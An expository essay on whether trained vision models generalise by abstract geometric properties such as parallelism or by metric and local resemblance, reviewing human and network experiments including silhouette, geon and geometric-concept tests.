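# Whether vision models generalise by abstract shape or by metric resemblance

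## Metric shape, abstract shape and distribution shift

A vision model learns from example images how to sort new images into categories. How well it does so depends on how the new images differ from the examples, including in shape. Suppose a researcher trains a model on pictures of upright squares, as one category among several, and then shows it two new figures. The first is a slanted parallelogram, made by sliding a square's top edge sideways. The second is a square with a slight taper, so that its top edge is a little shorter than its bottom edge. The tapered figure is far closer to the training squares by ordinary measurements, such as how far the corners moved and how much the angles changed. But the parallelogram keeps both of the square's pairs of parallel sides, while the tapered figure keeps only one.

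A model that goes by closeness to its training images should accept the tapered figure more readily. A model that has picked up something like "four straight sides in parallel pairs" should prefer the parallelogram. Researchers disagree about which description fits trained models: on one view they go by metric resemblance, meaning closeness on measures such as point displacement, overlap, angle or length; on another they acquire abstract shape; on a third it depends on the training. (Neither response would be a blunder, by the way. A parallelogram isn't a square, and a person who declines to call it one is right. The interest lies in which direction the learned category extends.)

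Most current vision models follow one of two designs. A convolutional network (CNN) applies layers of small filters across the image, so that early layers respond to features such as edges and later layers to larger arrangements of them. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention, which weights how much each patch uses information from each of the others. Neither design has a built-in detector for parallel sides, so any sensitivity a model has to parallelism comes from training.

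Distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training images and its test images, such as one caused by new cameras, lighting or backgrounds. The slanted parallelogram is an unusually clean case because only the shape changes, and a short formula gives the change exactly.

### What survives which change

In *A Layered View of Shape Perception*, the philosopher E. J. Green classifies shape properties by the transformations they survive. Metric properties survive at most the similarity transformations, which are moving, rotating, reflecting and uniformly resizing a figure. Being a square is metric. So are being a square with a 20-inch perimeter, which doesn't survive resizing, and having an exact location, which doesn't survive moving. Abstract properties survive all the similarity transformations and some others. Examples are being a triangle, being a parallelogram and having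 one hole.

Any change to a figure's abstract shape also changes its metric shape, but the reverse isn't true. A square can be turned into a parallelogram that isn't a square, for example, but it can't stop being a parallelogram and remain a square. Experimenters therefore can't alter abstract shape while holding a figure's measurements fixed. Green instead compares a change that breaks an abstract property with one that preserves it, making the second at least as large as the first by every available measurement. If the property-breaking change still has the bigger effect, those measurements don't explain the difference.

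Ranking properties by what they survive is an old idea. Felix Klein, in *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry*, the programme he wrote on joining the faculty at Erlangen in 1872, proposed it as a way of uniting the geometries of his day. Each geometry goes with a group of transformations, and its subject matter is whatever that group leaves unchanged. A larger group leaves less unchanged, and so lumps more figures together as equivalent. Todd and Petrov (2022), in *The many facets of shape*, a review of how geometry bears on human perception, set out the resulting ladder:

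| Property | Similarity | Affine | Projective | Topological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles; ratios between any two lengths | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| Parallelism; ratios of lengths along parallel lines | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| Straightness (points on one line stay on one line) | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| Number of holes | kept | kept | kept | kept |

The affine group adds stretching and shearing to the similarity transformations. All triangles are equivalent under it, and a circle is equivalent to any ellipse. The projective group also allows parallel lines to converge, as railway tracks do in a photograph. The topological group allows any continuous deformation without tearing or gluing, so a coffee mug and a doughnut are equivalent. The slanted parallelogram is affine-equivalent to the square, whereas the tapered figure is projectively equivalent to it but not affine-equivalent.

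Todd and Petrov concede that few people would say a circle and an ellipse have the same shape, and that the similarity group best matches the everyday use of "same shape". The ladder gives the phrase several exact senses but doesn't settle which one it ought to have. Which of them a given person or model is sensitive to is an empirical question.

### The affine map

An affine transformation has the form f(x) = Ax + b, where x is a point (for a flat figure, a pair of coordinates), A is a matrix that has an inverse, and b is a fixed displacement. For example, the shear that sends each point (x, y) to (x + 0.5y, y) turns a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) into a parallelogram. The bottom corners do not move, and the top corners move to (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 1). The two side edges grow from 1 to about 1.12, and the right angles become roughly 63 and 117 degrees, but opposite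 sides remain parallel.

That last fact holds for every affine map, and the reason is short. The step from a point p to a point q is q − p. After the map it is f(q) − f(p) = A(q − p), because b cancels. Now take two parallel segments, one with step d and the other with step kd. The map turns them into Ad and kAd, which are still parallel and still in the ratio k. The same argument with points along a single line shows that straight edges stay straight and midpoints stay midpoints. A polygon therefore keeps its number of sides. (The inverse matters because a matrix without one could squash the whole square onto a line.)

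The map need not preserve angles, lengths or aspect ratio. It preserves all angles only when A is a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling, which makes the map a similarity transformation.

Green lists square, rectangle and quadrilateral in rising order of stability. A rectangle stays a rectangle when stretched along one of its sides, but stretching it along its diagonal produces a parallelogram with no right angles. Affine maps can turn a square into any parallelogram but no other figure, and they don't distinguish rectangles from other parallelograms. A test built around affine equivalence therefore has to use the wider category of parallelograms.

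### Non-accidental properties

Much of the research on shape perception in people and models uses a related concept, the non-accidental property. This is a property of an image that stays largely stable across viewpoints, such as whether edges are straight or curved, or parallel or converging. Todd and Petrov credit the term to Witkin and Tenenbaum in 1983, and the psychologist Irving Biederman made it central to a theory of object recognition in 1987. The idea rests partly on probability. Two edges that line up in the world will line up in the image, but two that don't could line up in the image only from a rare viewpoint. Edges that line up in an image therefore probably line up in the world.

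Non-accidental properties overlap heavily with affine properties, since straightness and parallelism appear on both lists, but the match isn't exact. Straightness survives every projective transformation, which is more than an affine property has to do. Parallelism survives projection along parallel rays but fails under true perspective, so it is weaker than a non-accidental property should be. Green points out that perspective has little effect when an object's depth is small compared with its distance from the viewer, which is often the case, so parallelism, though exactly an affine property, works in practice as an approximate non-accidental one.

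Biederman and Bar had people compare pictures of three-dimensional objects. When one object had been rotated in depth, people found changes to non-accidental properties much easier to detect than metric changes. But Biederman and Bar pooled affine, projective and topological changes in their analysis, so their data can't show whether affine properties contributed to this difference, as Todd and Petrov note.

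A flat square tile photographed at a slant from far away appears as a parallelogram in the image, so a model trained on ordinary photographs may have seen many parallelograms labelled as square objects. If the model then classifies a parallelogram as a square, it may have learned something general about parallel sides, or it may just have seen enough similar images of tiles during training.

### Noticing a change and carrying a category across it

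The term "shape sensitivity" covers two different kinds of test. In a detection test, the subject sees two figures and reports whether, or where, the shape changed. In a generalisation test, the subject learns a category from some figures, and the experimenter checks whether the subject extends it to a new one. The question about the square and the parallelogram is about generalisation, but most of the human evidence comes from detection tests.

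The best controlled evidence of that kind comes from Todd, Weismantel and Kallie (2014), in *On the relative detectability of configural properties*. Observers saw a simple straight-edged figure for 300 milliseconds and then, after a brief delay, two more figures in succession. They had to pick the one that matched the first. The other figure had been changed in one of four ways. Stretching made it wider or narrower. Skewing made its vertical edges converge or spread, so that it tapered rather than slanting like a parallelogram. The third change put small bumps on the vertical edges, and the fourth put a small hole in the middle. Todd and colleagues varied the size of each change to find the point at which observers chose correctly 75% of the time.

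Observers were most sensitive to the hole, then to the bumps, then to the taper, and least sensitive to stretching. This order matches Klein's ladder from the top down: topological, projective, affine, metric. The hole might have been easier to detect because it altered more of the picture, so the team scored every change on nine measures of shape difference. None had a significant positive correlation with the observers' thresholds. Todd and Petrov report that the threshold for stretching was 10 to 30 times the threshold for the hole, whichever measure is used. Green points out that the order of difficulty stayed the same even in trials where, by almost every measure, the hole was the smallest change and the stretch the largest.

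Only four people took part, and two of them co-wrote the study, but a tenfold gap is hard to attribute to their individual quirks, and other experiments support the same conclusion. In an earlier study of wire figures by Todd, Chen and Norman, every altered figure had one segment turned by exactly 40 degrees. People were right 80% of the time when the turn affected only metric structure, 90% when it affected whether segments shared a plane (an affine property), and nearly always when it changed which segments met. Kayaert and Wagemans showed infants a triangle until they lost interest. Even at about three months, the infants then looked longer at a trapezoid than at a stretched triangle, although the stretch had displaced the outline at least as much.

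Green builds a theory of human vision on results like these. On this layered view, the visual system represents an object at several levels at once, for example as a set of points at certain locations, as a square, as a parallelogram and as a closed figure. The rival metric view allows only locations, distances, lengths and angles to be explicit. Green takes the term "explicit" from the vision scientist David Marr, and it means that information can be used without further processing. The tens and units are explicit in the numeral 63, but we have to work out its make-up in powers of two. Likewise, a list of corner coordinates determines whether two sides are parallel, but the visual system has to calculate this before it can use the answer.

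Green also warns against mistaking imprecise measurement for abstraction, and the warning applies fully to models. A system that measured angles imprecisely would accept a parallelogram with a mild slant, but it would accept a mild taper for the same reason. Its tolerance would therefore not be evidence that it had the category "parallelogram".

Green considers whether a defender of the metric view could explain the human results by adding a similarity rule, tuned so that affine-equivalent figures come out as close together. Green grants that some such rule could probably fit the data of Todd and colleagues, though it would be very complicated, and objects that the metric view does not explain why this rule should be the right one. That seems a fair philosophical objection. In practice, if every conceivable similarity rule counts as metric, no behaviour could be evidence against metric resemblance,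 so anyone testing a model has to fix the measures before seeing the results.

Another metric reply is that vision might store only the positions of critical features such as corners, so a hole or a bump stands out because it adds new ones. But the taper adds none, and observers still found it easier to detect than stretching. Green leaves open whether a better version of this reply could succeed. He also allows that affine relations are often easy to compute from image coordinates, so a coordinate-based account of vision might include them without major revision. Topology is harder to include, because no set of local checks, each limited to a fixed set of points, can in general determine whether a figure is connected.

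However, participants in the 2014 study did not learn a category, and the task penalised anyone who treated a stretched figure as equivalent to the original. How easily people notice a change need not determine how they categorise the figure. An observer could find the taper obvious and still group the tapered figure with the squares if asked. The experiment also didn't include a sheared figure.

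Research on how children extend new words comes closer to the right kind of test, and it gives less support to abstract shape. *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*, a study of children's noun learning, describes earlier findings in which children extended a new label to larger and smaller copies of an object but not to objects with different angles. The children seem to generalise only within the similarity group, but the example given is a change from a U-shape to an L-shape, which no affine map can produce, so the finding doesn't show whether they would extend the label to a sheared copy.

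In *The Visual Identification of Relational Categories*, Petrov, Van Horn and Todd (2011) trained people to categorise patterns of three dots by whether the dots lay on one line and whether the middle dot was equally far from the other two. People learned with feedback at a single orientation on a plain background, then generalised almost perfectly to new orientations and backgrounds without feedback. Petrov and colleagues gave the same task to a 2008 recognition program, one of the most successful of its time, which built complex image features from simple ones in layers. The program did well when orientation and background were fixed, but when they varied it could not identify the categories accurately, even after training on the varied images. It failed even though the task doesn't require abstract shape in Green's sense, since rotation is a similarity transformation.

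## The view that models generalise by local and metric resemblance

A model can recognise objects well and still fail on the dot patterns of Petrov and colleagues, perhaps because recognising objects doesn't require representing the relations between parts. Training adjusts a model's weights until its labels match those in the training set, and the model can use any feature that separates the categories. If stripes separate zebras from horses and a curved claw separates hammers from other tools, a model can score well without representing how the parts of a zebra or a hammer fit together.

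Defenders of this view infer that a vision model extends a category only as far as new images resemble its training images, in local details or overall measurements. They can also point out that a CNN's small filters are much better suited to edges and corners than to a relation such as two distant sides being parallel, which must stay the same however the figure varies physically.

Some experiments show that networks rely heavily on easy cues. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2023), a review that also includes new tests, describes work in which Malhotra and colleagues added a single pixel to natural photographs, its colour indicating the category. Networks trained on these images did far worse on images without the pixel, sometimes no better than chance. When only some categories had the pixel, the network had to learn the appearance of objects in the others,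 but it still relied on the pixel wherever there was one.

The argument shows that a classifier can do without global shape, but not that a trained one does. Global shape also separates the training images, so training might produce a representation of it anyway, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Scrambled silhouettes and jagged edges

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early experiments. It tested two CNNs, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five most probable.

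VGG-19 correctly identified 20 of 40 plain black silhouettes, so it was using some information about shape. In one silhouette it got wrong, the artist had simplified a bear's outline into mostly straight segments. People recognise the bear immediately, but the network's top five labels included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". Straight edges are common on warplanes but absent from real bears. From errors like this, Baker and colleagues proposed that the network responds to short stretches of contour, such as a straight edge or a tight curve, and is largely insensitive to how they are arranged. They called this the local contour feature hypothesis.

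To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they cut up each figure and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall form but kept most of the local edges. In the other, they kept the overall form but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. Ten people saw each version.

| Change to the silhouette | VGG-19 correct | People correct, one-second view | People correct, unlimited view |
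|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth outline | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The contrast is striking, although it rests on six pictures and one network. Rearranging the parts did affect the network, which gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability, on average, when the figure was intact. The sawtooth edge removed familiar contours, but it presumably also resembled curly fur, since poodles and curly-coated retrievers often appeared among the network's answers. Those answers still fit the local hypothesis, because people do not mistake an object with a jagged edge for a dog.

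The evidence on texture from the same study is weaker than later summaries suggest. Baker and colleagues filled the silhouette of one object with the surface of another, so that a teapot, for example, was covered in golf-ball dimples. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, states that the networks classified such images by texture. But in the original counts, VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label in 23 of 40 cases. The shape's label had the higher probability for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. The local contour hypothesis may explain this difference, because a hammer's claw or a trombone's long tubes are distinctive even in isolation, whereas animals differ more in proportions, such as neck length relative to the body.

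### Circles made of corners

In 2020 Baker, Lu and colleagues turned to a simpler and better controlled task. In *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, they retrained AlexNet to sort outlines into circles and squares, using 16,000 images that varied in size and position. In one version they adjusted only the final layer's weights, to test how well the features already learned from photographs would work, and in another they adjusted all the weights. The error rates on images held back from training were 1.7% and 1.0% respectively.

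The team then drew eight figures in which the parts conflicted with the whole. Four were squares with sides made of small half-circles, and four were circles made of small corners. Both versions classified all four squares as circles and two of the circles as squares. They correctly classified only the two circles with the smallest corners relative to the filters. VGG-19 gave the same answers.

Baker and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, a deeper network. Other researchers had trained it on photographs repainted so that texture no longer indicated the category, which was meant to make it rely more on shape. After it learned circles and squares, it labelled nearly every unusual figure a circle, including a rhombus. The exceptions were a rectangle and a right triangle, which it put closer to "square".

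That last result bears directly on the slanted parallelogram, because stretching a square along its diagonal produces a rhombus. The network therefore rejected one affine variant of the square, accepted another (the rectangle), and also accepted a triangle, which no affine map can make from a square. Sensitivity to right-angled corners would explain all three results. But they are at most a hint, because each came from a single picture, the network had only two labels to choose from, and it favoured "circle" so strongly that it gave that label even to a rectangle with extra corners attached to its sides.

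A network can tell plain circles and squares apart by their corners, so the first training set did not require it to learn anything else. To remove that shortcut, the team drew circles and squares out of straight lines, squiggles, clouds and stars, so that the small elements no longer indicated the answer. AlexNet learned these almost perfectly and now classified six of the eight conflicting figures by their overall form, while VGG-19 did so for four.

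This looks like success for global shape, but three follow-up tests on the retrained AlexNet count against it:

- The team drew circles and squares from short lines at random orientations. The network labelled 1,350 of 1,369 circles correctly but only 59 of 1,369 squares. (The paper gives the overall accuracy as 59.3%. Those counts come to 51.5%, which is about chance, and the paper's total of 2,378 images looks like a slip for 2,738.)
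- They broke four of the conflicting figures into disconnected pieces, so that no circle or square remained. The network gave every one the same label as before, with no reliable drop in confidence.
- They built a circle from fewer, larger corners. The network labelled it a square with 84.6% confidence.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the new training had only shifted the network towards larger filters. A large filter blurs small corners together and responds to the long, gentle curve they lie along. The feature is still local, because the filter responds whether or not such curves join into a ring. Only two labels were available, and "circle" is the reasonable one for a loose arc. To allow for this, the team also compared the raw scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Those didn't drop either, though with four figures only a large difference would have shown up.

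### Rearranged animals and impossible objects

Nicholas Baker and James Elder extended the silhouette work to a wider range of networks in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). They made figures they called Frankensteins by flipping the top half of each animal silhouette left to right and rejoining it to the bottom half. Except near the join, this preserves the local contour, though mirrored in the top half, but makes the relation between the two halves wrong.

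Jarvers and Neumann report that people did worse on the Frankensteins than on the originals, while the networks did equally well on both. Turning the figures upside down hurt people's performance less when the figures were already Frankensteins, which suggests that people had been using the whole animal. The networks again showed no difference. The result held for a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain, for the ResNet trained on repainted photographs, and for vision transformers. The transformer result shows that a lack of long-range connections can't be the full explanation, since attention links distant patches. Elder's guess, in AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), is that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

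*A failure to learn object shape geometry* (Heinke, Wachman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether six CNNs could learn to tell line drawings of possible objects from drawings of impossible ones. Each corner of an impossible object looks fine on its own, but no solid object could have all of them together, so the task requires combining local and global information. Human observers could do it reliably, but none of the CNNs could, whether trained from scratch or after earlier training on photographs.

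Heinke and colleagues had only 64 training drawings, which they expanded to 6,400 by rotating, flipping and zooming. Reviewers objected that this might be too few for a network to learn anything. The researchers replied that people need no training on such drawings, so a much larger training set would spoil the comparison with people. That reply addresses whether the networks resemble humans, but not whether they could have learned the distinction with more data. As better evidence, the published paper reports that the same kinds of network were highly accurate when local features alone could separate two sets of line drawings.

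In the first version of the experiment, the impossible objects were accidentally slightly smaller than the possible ones. The team noticed this after heat maps of the image regions that influenced the networks highlighted the background. They equalised the sizes and repeated the test, and the networks still failed. The episode shows how easily an unintended difference in measurements can get into a study of abstract shape.

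### How well the early results have aged

AlexNet dates from 2012 and VGG-19 from 2014, so claims about them are now historical. Even then, the evidence did not fully support the blanket conclusion that deep networks have no access to global shape. A network trained on photographs has rarely seen a silhouette. Jarvers and Neumann point out that it might use both local and global shape in photographs, with only the local features carrying over to silhouettes. In that case, the tests would detect only the learned features that survive a distribution shift.

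In their own experiments, they compared the networks' internal activity for natural images with activity for silhouettes whose local or global shape they had degraded. CNNs that pass information straight from layer to layer did not integrate shape across the figure. Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, or recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, were weakly selective for global shape. This selectivity appeared in the middle layers and faded towards the output, so a test that uses only the final label could miss it.

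In more recent work, reliance on local features looks like a common result of training on labelled photographs, though some models at least partly avoid it. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, describe an outline as a sum of waves, from broad undulations to fine wiggles, and note that people are much more sensitive to the broad ones than networks trained on ImageNet are. But *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that vision models differ in how holistically they process shape, and Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, examine the mechanism behind holistic processing. *Computational origins of shape perception* traces shape learning in general-purpose models to training on diverse views linked in time.

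### Local detail and closeness of the whole

This view makes two claims that are often described as one, though either could be true of a model without the other. The local claim is that a model relies on small pieces of the image and neglects their arrangement. The metric claim is that a model compares whole figures and accepts a new one if its points, lengths and angles are close enough to those of the training figures.

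The experiments above support the claim that models generalise by local resemblance, but several are evidence against the claim that they generalise by metric resemblance. Rearranging a camel's parts moves much of the outline a long way, yet VGG-19 still included "camel" in its top five. A sawtooth edge hardly moves the outline and leaves the figure overlapping almost completely with the original, yet the network failed on every figure altered this way. The circle built from corners is close to a plain circle on any measure of overall position, but the networks often labelled it a square. If the networks had been judging by the closeness of whole figures, each experiment should have given the opposite result. Baker and colleagues even suggest that these networks may have no access to overall measurements such as aspect ratio, which is a standard metric property.

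The results on impossible objects don't support the second claim either. A network that doesn't notice that parts can't fit together has failed to integrate them, but this doesn't show how it would treat two well-formed figures with slightly different angles. *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning* reports that CNNs lack people's heightened sensitivity to changed relations between parts, which doesn't show how they would treat such figures either.

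The limited evidence that models generalise by overall resemblance comes mostly from comparisons of internal activity. In a triplet test, researchers present a reference image and two alternatives, and see which alternative produces activity closer to that produced by the reference. Jarvers and Neumann report two such studies. Guest and Love found that results in lower layers depended heavily on whether the objects occupied the same place in the image. Tartaglini and colleagues found that networks matched objects by shape more often when their positions lined up, and that even a network with random weights strongly preferred shape. An untrained network has learned no shapes, so its preference must come from something like raw overlap, which is a crude kind of metric resemblance. None of these tests required a network to extend a category.

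The two claims also make different predictions for the sheared square. The shear described earlier tilts the side edges by about 27 degrees and changes every corner by the same amount. If the tapered figure's top edge is a fifth shorter than its base, its sides tilt by only about 6 degrees. A model that compares whole figures metrically should therefore accept the tapered figure more readily than the sheared one. A model that relies on local features should do the same if its features register angles finely. If its features are as coarse as "straight edge" and "corner", it should accept both figures about equally.

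However, a model could be insensitive to the arrangement of edges and still be sensitive to parallelism, a possibility the silhouette experiments do not address. To tell whether a four-sided figure has parallel sides, a model needs the orientations of the sides but not their positions. A model that only counted edge orientations across the image would find two orientations, each occurring twice, in any parallelogram, and three in the tapered figure. It could therefore prefer the parallelogram without using the positions of the edges.

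### Shepard's law and two kinds of distance

A different line of evidence seems to support metric resemblance much more directly. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation. If an animal or a person learns something about one stimulus, the probability of extending it to another falls with the distance between the two, steeply at first and then more gradually, and an exponential curve usually fits well. Researchers infer this distance from people's judgments rather than from physical measurements, by placing similar stimuli close together in a "psychological space".

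In *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (2025), Carstensen, Favila and Frankland asked whether a vision model's internal space could substitute for psychological space. They used six sets of 120 photographs (animals, cars, fruit, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set) for which people had rated the similarity of every pair. They ran the photographs through 24 models, including CNNs and vision transformers. The activity in a model's final hidden layer is a long list of numbers for each image. For each pair of images, they measured the angle between the two lists and used it as a distance to compare with the human rating.

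Human similarity fell with model distance along the kind of curve Shepard described. After averaging the pairs into 100 bins by distance, a straight line explained about 68% of the variation in the ratings, an exponential curve 82% and a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve 85%. The advantage of curved fits held in every model family, whatever the architecture or training task. Distance inside the models also explained about 87% of the variation in distance in the psychological space. A simple pixel-by-pixel difference explained 8%. (Averaging into bins removes a lot of scatter, so individual pairs fit less well than these figures suggest.)

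The title is a little misleading, because Carstensen and colleagues studied how people generalise and used models only to supply the distances. They did not teach a model a category and measure how far the model extended it.

Even if the models' own generalisation followed Shepard's law exactly, that would not show that they generalise by metric resemblance, because the law doesn't specify which differences between stimuli create distance.

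Shearing the unit square from the earlier example moves each of its two top corners by 0.5. Tapering the square instead moves each top corner inwards by 0.1. Two hypothetical models both generalise according to the same exponential rule, exp(−5d), where d is distance in the model's internal space.

In the first model, d is the total distance the corners move. The taper gives d = 0.2 and the shear gives d = 1. The model therefore extends the category to the tapered figure with strength 0.37 and to the parallelogram with strength 0.007.

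The second model represents a four-sided figure by q = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄, where the p's are the corners in order. q is zero for any parallelogram, because the diagonals share a midpoint. An affine map f(x) = Ax + b turns q into Aq, because the b's cancel, so if q is zero before the map it is zero afterwards. The distance d is now the size of the difference between a figure's q and the square's. The tapered figure has q = (−0.2, 0), which again gives d = 0.2 and a strength of 0.37. The sheared figure is a parallelogram, so d = 0 and the model extends the category to it with full strength.

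Both models fit Shepard's law perfectly and have an internal space with a well-defined metric, but one generalises by metric resemblance between the figures and the other by an abstract property. To tell them apart, we need to distinguish stimulus distance, which we can measure on the figures before any model processes them, from internal distance, which depends on what the model has learned to register or ignore. If internal distance counted as "metric resemblance", the term would cover every possible result. Green's tuned similarity rules had the same problem.

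The most informative part of the study is the comparison with pixels, which shows that the models' internal distances are very different from raw image differences. The crudest version of the metric view is therefore wrong about these models. The comparison does not rule out a version based on outlines, lengths or angles, because photographs of fruit and furniture differ in colour, texture, pose and shape all at once, and the researchers did not try to separate these.

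The fit was also worst for the most similar pairs, which people rated as more alike than the models' distances predicted. Two giraffes, for instance, could be too far apart in a model's space. A square and its sheared or tapered copy would probably be among these highly similar pairs too. The overall curve is therefore least reliable for the small, controlled changes of shape that the disagreement is about.

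## The view that trained models acquire abstract shape

The hypothetical model that puts every parallelogram at zero distance from a square does so only because someone chose a formula with that result. Defenders of the abstract view think ordinary training can produce a similar result without anyone choosing it.

The argument for this view starts from the variation within natural categories. Mugs can be squat or tall, and the rim of a single mug appears as a circle from above and as a narrower ellipse from lower down. A door photographed at an angle has no right angles in the image. To label all these images correctly, a model has to disregard many differences in length and angle while still telling mugs from bowls and doors from windows. Training should therefore favour features that respond to what stays constant within a category. Affine properties are good candidates because they hardly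 change with viewpoint when a flat surface is far away. On this argument, a model can learn such features from varied examples and a penalty for wrong labels, without built-in geometry.

This is plausible, but a model could also handle the variation by representing lengths and angles coarsely, which Green warns against mistaking for abstraction. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison like Green's, in which the metric change is at least as large as the abstract change.

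### Solids matched in pixel difference

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, made this comparison with geons, the simple solids that Biederman's theory treats as the parts of objects. They used 22 triplets from earlier research by Kayaert and colleagues. Each triplet has a base geon and two variants that differ from it in opposite directions. For example, if the base has a gently curved axis, one variant has a more curved axis (a metric change) and the other has a straight axis (a non-accidental change). In pixels, the metric variant differs from the base at least as much as the non-accidental one does, and usually more, but people see the non-accidental variant as more different.

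The researchers ran a triplet test on each model's internal activity, counting a success when the non-accidental variant was farther from the base than the metric variant was. Guessing would succeed half the time. A model that compared raw pixels should do worse, because the design usually makes the metric variant differ more from the base in pixels.

The team tested CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, three CNNs trained on photographs. In the early layers, the metric variant was the more distant one, as it is in pixels. The success rate generally rose through the layers, reached 100% in some of the upper ones and dipped slightly at the output. All three networks beat chance, but five simpler models that process an image in a single step, including raw pixels and a grid of edge filters, did not. The trained networks therefore clearly departed from the study's explicit metric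 baseline.

Two details complicate the result. People reliably treat straight and curved axes as very distinct, but the networks tended not to, and this was the only pattern in their mistakes. The original 1999 version of HMAX, a model of the visual cortex, also beat chance with no training on photographs. Its features are set by hand and respond to edges and rough corners, so some of the sensitivity to non-accidental changes may come from fairly simple features, without any learning about categories.

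Kubilius and colleagues found a similar reversal with nine invented shapes, which were spiky, smooth or cube-like and came in tall, square and wide versions. People group these shapes by their surface character and largely ignore their proportions. The upper layers of the networks did too, whereas most of the simple models followed the overall outline. Tall and wide spiky shapes overlap poorly, so the networks' grouping is good evidence against metric resemblance of whole figures. It is weaker evidence for abstract shape, because spikes are local features and Baker and colleagues' local contour hypothesis would predict the same grouping.

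The geon experiment is a detection test. If a network extended categories according to its internal distances, it would extend a category from the base geon to the metric variant more readily than to the non-accidental one. But nobody taught the networks a category based on the geons. (MindSet: Vision, a later collection of tests for vision models, also includes non-accidental changes.)

### Forty-three geometric concepts

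A more recent group of studies covers a much wider range of geometry. In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues devised a visual test for the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with little or no formal schooling. Each item has six pictures. Five share a concept, such as parallel lines, but differ in other ways, and the participant must pick the one that lacks it. The test covers 43 concepts in seven classes, with one item per concept.

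Early in 2025 Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues, in *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, gave these items to five CNNs trained on ImageNet. They didn't train the networks on the task. For each picture they took the activity in the network's last layer and measured its similarity to the activity for the other five. The picture with the lowest average similarity counted as the network's choice, so guessing would be right one time in six. Converted from percentages into numbers of items, the results were:

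| Class of concept | Items | ResNet-18 correct | Range across the five CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean geometry | 8 | 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Geometrical figures | 9 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Chiral figures (mirror images) | 4 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Metric properties | 7 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Topology | 4 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Symmetrical figures | 3 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Geometrical transformations | 8 | 1 | 1 |

ResNet-18, the best of the five, solved 16 of the 43 items. (The published figure is 40%, or 18 of 45, which apparently includes two practice items on colour and orientation.) Euclidean geometry was the only class in which any network did reliably better than chance. The topology scores are hard to reconcile with the abstract view. Topological properties are the most stable in Klein's hierarchy, and one of the four topological concepts is holes, which Todd and colleagues' observers noticed most easily. Yet four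 of the five networks each solved only one topology item, about as many as they would by guessing.

The classes also mix metric and abstract properties. "Euclidean geometry" includes straight and parallel lines, but also right angles, which are metric. "Metric properties" includes the midpoint of a segment, which every affine map preserves. "Geometrical figures" includes both squares and parallelograms. A score for a whole class therefore can't show whether a network does better on abstract properties than on metric ones.

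Upadhyay and colleagues also compared layers within ResNet-18. Performance generally improved towards the last layer, but it declined for geometrical transformations. They suggest that the usual training, which includes altered copies of the images, makes networks treat such copies alike. A network could therefore score low on these items and still generalise well. If it gives the same response to a figure and its sheared copy, it will put both in the same category, but it can't detect the shear. The 18-layer ResNet did better overall than versions with 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers.

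Wang and Varma (2025), in *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, extended the test to eight models, including vision transformers and vision-language models, which learn to match images with captions. The two vision transformers scored highest. ViT, trained on labelled photographs, scored 46.7%, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels, scored 48.9%. The two versions of the vision-language model CLIP scored 37.8% and 33.3%. ALIGN, another vision-language model, scored 24.4%, which is not reliably better than guessing, although it had the largest training set, with 700 million examples.

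These percentages again seem to be out of 45, so DINOv2's lead over ResNet-18 amounts to four items. ResNet-50 scored 33.3% in the first study and 37.8% in the second, a difference of two items for the same design. The transformers were also trained on far more images than the CNNs (14 million for ViT and 142 million for DINOv2, against 1.3 million), so the comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of data.

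People's average scores were 37.7% for Western children aged three to six, 65.3% for the Mundurucu and 85.1% for Western adults. The transformers matched or beat the young children in all seven classes and fell below both of the other groups in all seven. No model got more than a third of the symmetrical figures right. (The earlier study put the young children at 62.8% and the Mundurucu at 90.7%, which made the CNNs look much worse. Those figures equal the shares of concepts, 27 and 39 of 43, on which each group beat chance, and so are probably not average accuracies.)

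The classes that are hard for people also tend to be hard for the models. Across the seven class averages, ViT's scores correlated at 0.93 with the young children's, and DINOv2's at 0.91. These correlations are impressive, but a model can show a similar pattern of difficulty while solving few items. DenseNet had the strongest correlation with the children among the first five CNNs, at 0.81, but solved the fewest items, 11 of 43.

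Such agreement does not require abstract shape either. If the odd picture in the Euclidean items looks more different from the rest, those items would be easy for children, networks and a plain comparison of pixels. None of these studies reports how a pixel or outline comparison would have scored. Raw overlap would probably do badly where the five matching pictures vary a lot in size and orientation, but other metric measures could do well. For example, a model that measured the angle between the two lines in the parallel-lines item would get zero for five pictures and a nonzero angle for the sixth.

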